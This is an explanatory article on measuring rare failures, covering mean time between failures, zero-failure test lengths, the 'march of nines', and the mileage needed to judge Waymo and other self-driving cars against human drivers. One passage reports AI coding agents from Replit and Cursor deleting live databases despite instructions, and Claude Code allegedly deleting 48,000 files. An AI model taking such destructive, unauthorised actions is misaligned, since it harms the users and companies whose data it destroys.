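# Why AI systems that fail rarely take longer and cost more to test

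## What is the time between failures, for a car or an AI agent?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions for a stated length of time. Engineers can measure it directly by running the system and counting its failures, which works well when failures are common. If a machine fails about once every ten hours, engineers who run it for four days will see nine or ten failures, enough to judge it fairly well. If it fails about once every ten thousand hours, ten failures will take about a hundred thousand hours, or more than eleven years on one machine. Running a hundred copies at once would shorten the test to about six weeks, but the engineers would still have to pay for a hundred thousand hours of machine time.

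Self-driving cars now fail rarely. AI agents fail far more often. These are AI models that use tools and act over many steps without a person directing each one. Their developers want to give them work in which even a rare failure is expensive.

### Failures, exposure and rates

A failure is an event that the tester has defined in advance as unacceptable, such as a crash of a stated severity or a task done incorrectly. Exposure is the total amount of operation the tester observes, in miles, hours, steps or tasks. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average exposure between failures. The "time" can be a distance or a number of tasks. Engineers also use mean time to failure, for parts they discard after one failure. A car returns to the road after a repair and an agent starts its next task, so MTBF suits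 both better.

A count of failures means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give an example in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* from California, where companies testing self-driving cars report disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode. Their dataset has 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile, because some drove much more than others.

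A failure rate is an average over the whole exposure, while the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next instant, given no failure so far. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, formally defines the hazard rate as the probability that an item that has survived to time t fails between t and t + Δt, divided by Δt, in the limit as Δt shrinks to zero.

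For many machines the hazard rate follows a "bathtub curve". It starts high because of early defects, falls to a low, steady level, and rises again as parts wear out. AI systems have no parts to wear out, but Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, point out that a model can "age" quickly when its input data drift away from its training data. Pan and colleagues also warn that changing the model, prompt or tool can invalidate evidence from the previous configuration, so an MTBF describes a particular version rather than the product as a whole.

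### The constant-rate model

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Call it λ. Cut t hours of operation into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, the product approaches an exponential:

R(t) = exp(−λt) = exp(−t/MTBF)

R(t) is the probability of running for time t without a failure, and the MTBF is 1/λ.

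A system with an MTBF of 100 hours has about a 90% chance, exp(−0.1), of running for ten hours without failure, but only a 37% chance, exp(−1), of running for a hundred. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives the same result as the share that fail, which is 63% by the hundredth hour. Half have failed by hour 69. People often take an MTBF of 100 hours to mean a hundred hours without failure, which is wrong nearly two times in three. An operator who wants a 99% chance of completing a hundred-hour job without failure needs an MTBF of about 9,950 hours, roughly a hundred times the length of the job.

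Testers rely heavily on another consequence of the model. If the hazard never changes, a machine that has run for a hundred hours has the same 90% chance of surviving the next ten as a machine just switched on. A hundred hours on one machine is then as informative as one hour on each of a hundred machines, which is why the copies in the opening example could shorten the wait. NIST recommends the model for the flat stretch of the bathtub curve, and suggests approximating a changing rate by a series of constant ones, week by week or month by month. The model may fit an AI agent less well. If the agent's hazard rises or falls during a run (one attempt at one task, from start to finish), many short runs cannot replace a long one.

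### One car, several MTBFs

The choice of what to count as a failure can change the MTBF by a factor of a hundred or more. Vehicles covered 3.29 trillion miles on US roads in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The third column below divides those miles by NHTSA's crash counts. But many crashes involve two or more vehicles, and a company testing a car wants to know how far one vehicle goes before it is in a crash. The last column therefore divides the miles by the number of vehicles involved, which the US National Safety Council (NSC) lists beside the crash counts.

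| Event, US, 2024 | Crashes | Miles per crash | Miles per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| Non-fatal injury crash | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million | 1.07 million |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 90.8 million | 59.2 million |

A tester who counts only fatal crashes has to observe about 170 times as much driving per event as one who counts every police-reported crash. Counting deaths instead of fatal crashes gives one death per 84 million miles. For 2025, an early estimate from NHTSA (2026) is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million.

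Even the figure for "any crash" depends on which crashes are counted. NSC estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, which cuts the average distance between crashes from 533,000 miles to about 251,000. Operators of self-driving cars follow an even stricter rule. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Few human drivers would call the police about the dents and scratches from such collisions.

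Waymo's own rates vary in the same way. Over 220.6 million miles without a human driver, through March 2026, it had 0.71 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, or one per 1.4 million miles. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened happened once per 3.3 million miles. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a rate of 0.01 per million miles, which is rounded and could mean anything from one per 67 million miles to one per 200 million. Its other figures imply about three such crashes in total, so a reasonable estimate is one per 74 million miles, but three crashes are too few to give a reliable average.

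The MTBF also depends on where people drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. If an injury crash counts as a failure, the human MTBF is about 138,000 miles in San Francisco and 493,000 miles in Phoenix. Comparing a car's record in either city with a national average would be misleading.

### From a wrong answer to a deleted database

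Agent failures vary in severity at least as much as car failures, and there is less agreement on what counts as one. Mishra and colleagues count any deviation from expected performance. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which adapts reliability engineering to agents, counts a task that the agent leaves incomplete or completes badly. Pan and colleagues count even a correct answer as a reasoning failure if the reasoning behind it is unsound, but they credit an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the job to a person. That handover would be a success under their definition and an unfinished task under the one in *Beyond pass@1*, so the same week of work could yield two quite different MTBFs.

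Companies worry most about a different kind of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The TechRadar headline *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* refers to a similar accident, allegedly caused by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

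Nobody can tell from such stories how often this happens, because they leave out the number of runs that ended harmlessly. For this reason, Pan and colleagues don't calculate rates from incident reports and use them only to sort causes.

An average score doesn't measure how severe failures are either, because it gives a badly formatted answer and a deleted file the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues grade violations by severity and keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look excellent.

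### Miles, hours, steps and human working time

For cars, the usual unit is miles, which can be converted to hours using an average speed. At an assumed 30 miles per hour, the 90.8 million miles per fatal crash are about three million hours of driving. For agents, hours can mean either running time or the time a human expert would need for the same work. Imagine an agent whose tasks would each take an expert two hours. The agent finishes each in half an hour, using 100 steps, and gets one task in twenty wrong. Its MTBF is 20 runs, 2,000 steps, 10 hours of running time, or 40 hours of human work. All four figures describe the same failures, but reading "40 hours" as running time would overstate the agent's MTBF fourfold.

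Counting steps has a further problem. The rate of errors per step is not a failure rate, because an agent can recover from an error and still complete the task. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an older essay on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that US drivers make one fatal error in ten billion decisions, based on about one traffic death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. One reader objected that most of those decisions are not matters of life and death, and that a driver who makes a bad one can usually correct it with the next. Likewise, an agent that mistypes a command can read the error message and try again without failing the task.

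The most widely quoted measure of AI agents, the time horizon, is expressed in human working time. The term comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire, rather than somebody who already knows the project, could finish in two hours.

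A two-hour time horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Adding tasks together does not lengthen the horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the exposure is a thousand hours but the task length is still one hour.

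### Average performance and reliability

Most AI tests measure capability, or whether a system can do a task at all, and report an average over many tasks. Validating reliability means measuring how rarely the system fails at tasks it can do. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

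An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on repeated runs of one task. They average the score over all tasks. An agent that scores 50% on a benchmark by always solving the same half of the tasks has a consistency of 1, and a user can learn which jobs to give it. An agent that solves every task half of the time has the same average but a consistency of 0, and its user can't learn this. Real agents fall in between. METR found that a GPT-5 agent, on tasks near its time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest.

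To see whether reliability improves along with capability, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. However, the newest models broke rules much less often.

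These results are good evidence that an agent's average and consistency can change independently, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. Running 165 tasks five times each gives 825 runs, in which a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would have about an 8% chance of appearing at all. An agent can also have a high consistency score and a poor MTBF, since one that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

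Both kinds of test become more expensive as systems improve. Once an agent passes every task in a capability test, testers must find harder tasks, which for agents usually means longer ones, and pay experts to do them first. A reliability test can keep the same tasks, but testers must run them more times to see failures. An agent that succeeds half of the time will fail about fifty tasks in a set of a hundred. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time, testers would have to run the whole set ten times to expect one failure. METR gives a related reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon, which is that it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time.

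Showing that an agent is reliable at long tasks takes many runs, and the total running time is the number of runs multiplied by the length of each. A thousand runs of a task that takes the agent 15 minutes add up to 250 hours. If the task takes eight hours, the same thousand runs add up to 8,000 hours.

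## How long must a test run to show that failures are rare?

The shortest reliability test, which engineers call a zero-failure test, runs a system for a fixed amount of exposure and passes it only if nothing fails. Its length depends on the mean time between failures (MTBF) that the system has to reach and on how confident the tester wants to be that the system reaches it.

### The zero-failure test

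Suppose a buyer wants an MTBF of at least 1,000 hours. The tester's main worry is passing a system that falls short, so consider one exactly at the limit, with an MTBF of M. Under the constant-rate model, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is exp(−T/M), and any worse system has a smaller chance. For a confidence level C, the tester makes T long enough to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

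exp(−T/M) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) × M

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the test has to last about three times the MTBF, or 3,000 hours. At 99% confidence, it has to last 4.6 times the MTBF. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, applies these formulas to self-driving cars. It mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which requires a test of only 0.7 times the MTBF.

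The 95% means that a system at or below the limit has at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough. Suppose a tester tries 100 systems, of which 95 fall just short and five never fail. About five of the bad systems will pass by luck, along with all five good ones, so about half of the systems that pass will be bad.

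For an agent that does separate tasks, it is easier to count tasks than hours. If the agent fails each task with probability p, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the agent has to pass 299 tasks in a row. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, the same factor of three as before. The result applies to the agent in use only if the test tasks resemble the ones it will do there, in kind and in proportion.

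Good systems often fail a zero-failure test. An agent that fails one task in 200 fails half as often as the 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tasks in a row. For an 80% chance, a developer would need an agent that fails only about one task in 1,340, which is about 13 times better than the test can prove.

### Allowing a failure or two

The tester can make the test fairer by allowing some failures and running it for longer. If x is the length of the test divided by the MTBF, the chance of at most one failure is exp(−x)(1 + x), which falls to 5% when x is 4.74. The chance of at most two failures is exp(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), which falls to 5% when x is 6.30. So the 95% test grows from 3.0 MTBFs to about 4.7 with one allowed failure and 6.3 with two. For the agent with the 1% limit, the test grows from 299 tasks to 473 with one allowed failure and 628 with two.

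A good system is more likely to pass the longer test. With two failures allowed, a system needs an MTBF about four times the required one to have an 80% chance of passing, compared with 13 times in the shorter test. If the tester allows ten failures and runs the test for 17 times the required MTBF, a system needs about twice the required MTBF for the same chance.

The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to start with a zero-failure test, extend it to 4.7 MTBFs after one failure, and then to 6.3 after a second. This gives a system exactly at the limit three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%.

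Allowing failures also makes the quality of the records more important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing real danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed, not how. They found that even an assessor who tries to read such a log cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

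### Measuring a rate and comparing two systems

Passing a test shows only that the failure rate is below some limit. An insurer setting a price, or a company choosing between two products, may need to know the rate itself. Measuring it takes far more testing, because the count of rare events varies a lot by chance. If a tester counts x failures, the typical random error is about √x, so the 95% margin is about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. Halving the margin to 10% quadruples the number to about 384.

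To show that one system is slightly better than another, a tester has to measure a small difference between two rates. Kalra and Paddock first treat one of the rates as exactly known. Call the known rate H and the new system's rate λ. The exposure needed is

T = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring the new system better when it fails as often as the old one. The value 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the new system fails 20% less often, T is about 124 times the old system's MTBF. If it fails 5% less often, T is about 2,350 times that MTBF.

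A company comparing two new agents doesn't know either agent's failure rate in advance. With the same error limits and equal testing of each agent, detecting a 20% difference takes about 278 MTBFs per agent, or about 557 in total.

The table shows the exposure for three MTBFs. In the last two rows, the MTBF is that of the worse system.

| What the tester shows, at 95% confidence | Exposure in MTBFs | MTBF 10 hours | MTBF 1,000 hours | MTBF 100,000 hours |
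|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTBF is at least this long, no failures | 3.0 | 30 hours | 3,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| The same, with one failure | 4.7 | 47 hours | 4,700 hours | 470,000 hours |
| The same, with two failures | 6.3 | 63 hours | 6,300 hours | 630,000 hours |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 96 | 960 hours | 96,000 hours | 9.6 million hours |
| 20% fewer failures than a known rate | 124 | 1,240 hours | 124,000 hours | 12.4 million hours |
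| 20% fewer failures than a second system, testing both | 557 | 5,570 hours | 557,000 hours | 55.7 million hours |

On one machine running continuously, a 30-hour test takes just over a day, a 300,000-hour test takes 34 years and a 12.4-million-hour test takes about 1,400 years. Serious failures are rarer still in cars, so the same formulas give test distances of hundreds of millions of miles or more.

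### Running many copies at once

Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours of testing needed. A hundred copies can complete the 300,000 hours in about four months, and ten thousand can do it in 30 hours. Copies of an agent are much easier to add than copies of a car, so money is more likely than time to limit the testing of agents.

Adding up the hours is valid only if the copies fail independently. If an agent always gives the same answer to the same input, a tester who sees it pass one task 299 times learns no more than from seeing it pass once. Copies that share a narrow set of tasks, or a simulated website that never goes down, have a milder form of the same problem.

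*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who wants to know whether a fleet of self-driving cars is as safe as human drivers, but isn't sure that the outcome of one mile is independent of the next. At some point, more miles without a failure begin to lower the assessor's confidence, because a long run of successes can mean either that failures are rare or that successes come in long streaks, in which case the miles contain much less information than their number suggests. Some failures along the way can let confidence grow again.

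### What an update does to the evidence

All of these formulas assume that the system stays the same during the test, but developers keep changing it, often to fix the cause of a failure that the test found. The test has to start again after each fix, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw no way to gain confidence that this hasn't happened except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

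If a hundred copies need four months to complete a test, a developer who releases an update every six weeks will replace each version before its test is finished. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a fatal crash would probably lead to a redesign, which could make the data on fatalities obsolete. The newsletter article *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* says that new equipment, or driving in a new area, can also make old data less predictive.

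Whether an update voids the old evidence or only weakens it depends on what the tester knows about the change. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that standard statistical methods treat any change to the system or its use as a fresh start. It offers a Bayesian alternative, which combines test results with what an assessor already believes. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that an update did no harm, however good or bad the old version was. Then even an endless perfect record for the old version justifies only 90% confidence in the new one before it has run at all. By the paper's formula, raising this to 95% takes further failure-free running of at least three quarters of the required MTBF, compared with three MTBFs when starting again. This reduction depends entirely on the assessor's 90% figure.

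If the assessor believes only that new versions are usually at least as good as old ones, the old version's record can even count against the new one. In one of the paper's examples, confidence in the new version starts to fall after the old version has handled about 500 million demands without a failure. By then the old version has proved so good that it is likely to be one of the exceptions whose replacement is worse.

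A simpler shortcut is to assume that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one and start the new test from what was known about the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can be too optimistic even if the new software is certain to be better.

For example, suppose the old software was equally likely to be perfect or to fail one task in ten. An update leaves perfect software unchanged and reduces the failure rate of faulty software to one task in a hundred. The new version then passes 100 tasks in a row. Software that fails one task in ten would almost never do this, so an assessor who uses the old failure rate concludes that the software is almost certainly perfect, with an expected failure probability of about one in 376,000. But software that fails one task in a hundred passes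 100 tasks in a row 37% of the time, so the correct figure is about one in 373, roughly a thousand times higher.

To use these methods, engineers need a reason to believe that a change did no harm, which is hard to give for machine learning. An engineer who adds an independent emergency brake can argue that the car will now fail only in some of the cases where it failed before. But retraining a model can change its behaviour in any situation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers can't explain well enough how the models work.

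### Reliability that testing alone cannot show

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defend this requirement as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

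In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993): a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. This implies an MTBF of about ten billion hours, so one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once, and ten thousand copies would take 114 years. One failure is too few for a fair test, so they also worked out a test that could distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. That test needs three failures, which ten thousand copies would take 342 years, on average, to produce.

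Butler and Finelli called any rate below one failure in ten million hours "ultrareliable". They thought life-critical systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies. Even if none of the ten copies failed, the test would have to run for about 340 years to show that the system met this threshold.

They found one kind of system that takes much less time to test. If a system acts only once a day and a tester can check each action in a tenth of a second, the ten billion hours of operation can be tested in 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so checking each one in a tenth of a second saves no time.

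Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction, asking what a tester may conclude from a period without failures. Suppose the tester starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If every failure rate is assumed to be equally likely before testing, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester first has to observe a billion. The two researchers admitted that the assumption isn't realistic.

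They therefore considered an observer who had an opinion about the system before the test. The observer sees a thousand hours without a failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test. The thousand hours raised it by only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior belief. A shorter test can be enough, but only if there is good evidence from other sources that the system is reliable.

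Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software standard of the time, which relied on good development practice and set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidance told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and to add separate safety systems if a plant needed more. Testing software to that limit takes 29,956 demands without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

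Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that how low a failure rate a tester can show depends on the system and the budget. Looking back after two decades, they complained that other writers had credited them with a hard limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to other parts of the test, such as the software that decides whether each result is correct. If that software misses half of all failures, the measured MTBF will be twice the true value, and more runs won't correct the error.

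### The march of nines

Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress is a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

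Each additional nine takes about ten times as many tasks to prove. At 95% confidence, a zero-failure test takes 29 tasks for one nine, 299 for two, 2,995 for three, 29,956 for four and 299,572 for five. Suppose a team needs one year of engineering for each nine and can test 1,000 tasks a day. Testing the third nine takes three days, which adds little to the year of engineering. Testing the fifth takes ten months, almost as long as the engineering, and testing the sixth takes more than eight years.

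Even the engineering work needed for each nine may not stay constant if the team can find faults only by waiting for failures. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which five successive bug fixes cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. They fitted a curve in which each fix reduces the failure rate by the same factor. This is a march of nines, with about 1.6 fixes per nine. On this curve, the program would reach their flight target after 23 fixes, but the last bug would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running time.

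Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at much more modest levels of reliability. They followed a command-and-control system through 130 failures, with a fix after each one. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, its estimated mean time to failure grew 3.7 times, while the total testing time grew almost 12 times. If that trend continued, a tenfold improvement would take about 80 times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often, and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

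Karpathy was giving a rough impression of a few nines, and he didn't separate building from testing. His rule could still hold if a company's exposure grows tenfold with each nine, as it might while a fleet is expanding quickly. Otherwise, engineers need ways to find faults without waiting for them to cause failures in normal operation.

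## How many miles have self-driving cars needed?

Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was too little driving to tell whether the cars injured or killed people less often than human drivers do. In their 2016 report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving would be enough. Google's project has since become Waymo, whose cars have now driven about as many miles as the shortest of Kalra and Paddock's tests for deaths requires.

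### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock used American drivers' 2013 record as their benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They assumed that every mile carries the same risk and that the cars can drive anywhere a person can. To turn miles into years, they imagined 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, and no company was known to have one that large.

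They then applied the three tests from the previous section, all at 95% confidence. The table shows how many miles each test requires and, in brackets, how long the 100 cars would take to drive them.

| Failure counted | Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | Rate to within 20% | Rate 20% lower than human drivers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
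| Reported injuries | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

If the cars were only 5% better than people at avoiding deaths, the last test would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years. The two researchers concluded that test-driving these cars before release could not establish their safety, at least as measured by deaths and injuries.

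The benchmark has changed a little since then. At the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, the zero-failure test takes 272 million miles. Safer roads make the test longer, since at the 1994 rate of 1.73 it would have taken only 173 million. The agency's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) reports a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would mean 303 million if it held for a whole year.

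### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They drove about 51 million of those miles in the last three months, which would have taken RAND's imaginary fleet more than two years.

Very few of these miles came before the service opened. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. Even a perfect record over that distance would show only that the cars fail fewer than about 40 times per million miles. Waymo therefore had to rely on other evidence when it decided to open the service, and the evidence on injuries came from carrying passengers afterward.

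Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The crash counts in the last column follow from the reductions it reports.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | about 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | about 80 |
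| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | about 3 |

With 183 injury crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 14%. With 80 airbag crashes, it is about 22%, close to the 20% that Kalra and Paddock used as their example. Three serious crashes are too few for a useful estimate, since the true rate could be from one per 31 million miles to one per 440 million. But even the higher rate is about 85% below the human one, so Waymo has enough data to show that serious crashes are rarer than with human drivers.

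It could show this with far fewer miles than the RAND table suggests because the difference is so large. Detecting a 20% improvement takes about 124 human MTBFs. A fleet that fails 80% less often than people has an 87% chance of passing a test of 6.3 human MTBFs that allows two failures. At Waymo's benchmark rates, that test takes 1.7 million miles for injury crashes and 30 million for serious ones.

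These results depend on the human benchmark, which is harder to measure than Waymo's own crashes. Waymo's injury benchmark corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to the police (32% of them, by a federal estimate). It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they change the result, and Waymo chose them to evaluate its own cars.

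### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the Waymo crashes that people wouldn't have reported, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

The three researchers started with the crash reports that companies had to send to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter, mostly because the incident was not on a public road, was not really a crash, or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of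 these, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

The figures for human drivers come from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas of Arizona, California and Texas, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%, and its rate of crashes with an injury was 81% lower.

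The mix of cities has little effect on the overall reduction. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while human driving was spread quite differently, which could distort the totals even if each city's figures were right. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

A bigger weakness is that Teoh and colleagues had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, which they call perhaps their main limitation. They counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes" and 16% of those marked "no". Their labels clearly reflect real differences between crashes, but a stricter or more lenient reader would get a different rate.

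Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone aboard. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference in injuries between Waymo and human-driven cars.

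Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that human drivers are far too low a standard. The human figures include people who are drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe", and that a comparison with how well a person could drive is also legitimate. That comparison would need the number of miles that sober, attentive people drive, which nobody records. It would also need more test miles, because better drivers crash less often.

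The study's estimates for particular kinds of crash are much less precise. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, 91% less often than human drivers, with a confidence interval from 63% to 98%. They collided with cyclists three times, 19% more often than human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% less often to nearly four times as often. Fifty million miles, though plenty for studying crashes in general, were far too few for crashes with cyclists. Waymo's later figures, from more than five times as many miles, show 86% fewer cyclist injuries than the human benchmark.

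### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

The IIHS sample contains no fatal Waymo crash, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers in the study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of being involved in none.

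Waymo's total has since grown to 271.3 million miles, almost the 272 million that the updated RAND test requires. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because RAND counted deaths per mile, while a company counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. The fair benchmark is therefore the rate per mile at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, which is higher and so takes fewer miles to test against.

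At the IIHS rate of one fatal crash per 45 million miles, a test with no fatal crashes takes 136 million miles. The distance rises to 215 million if one crash is allowed and 285 million if two are. Waymo has driven more than 215 million miles but just under 285 million, which would be enough if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash, but not two.

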